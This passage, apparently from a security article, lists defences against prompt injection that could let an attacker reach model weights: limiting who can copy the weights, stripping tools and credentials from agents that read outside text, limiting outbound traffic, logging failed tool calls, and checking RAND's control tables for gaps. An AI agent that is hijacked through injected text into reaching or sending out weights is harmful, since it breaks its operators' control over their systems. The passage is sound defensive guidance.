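3. Reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, and give those who remain hardware security keys.
4. Remove command tools and saved credentials from agents that read outsiders' text, or confine those agents to a sandbox.
5. Limit outgoing traffic from every system that holds a copy.
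6. Choose models that resist injection well, and add filters and monitoring.

Resistance to injection comes last because it leaves the other routes open and an attacker can keep trying. It is still worth having. David C recommends recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failures may give an early warning.

RAND has published tables that match security controls to the threats on OWASP's earlier list. The table for models built into a company's internal products contains 23 controls. Five address prompt injection and three address model theft, but none is listed for both. Restricting what the LLM can reach on the network, the control that would do most to keep prompt injection from leading to model theft, is listed for neither. A company that assigns controls from such a table should also make one person responsible for tracing the paths from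 its LLM applications to its weights, and for doing so again whenever an agent gets a new tool or a service account gets a new role.
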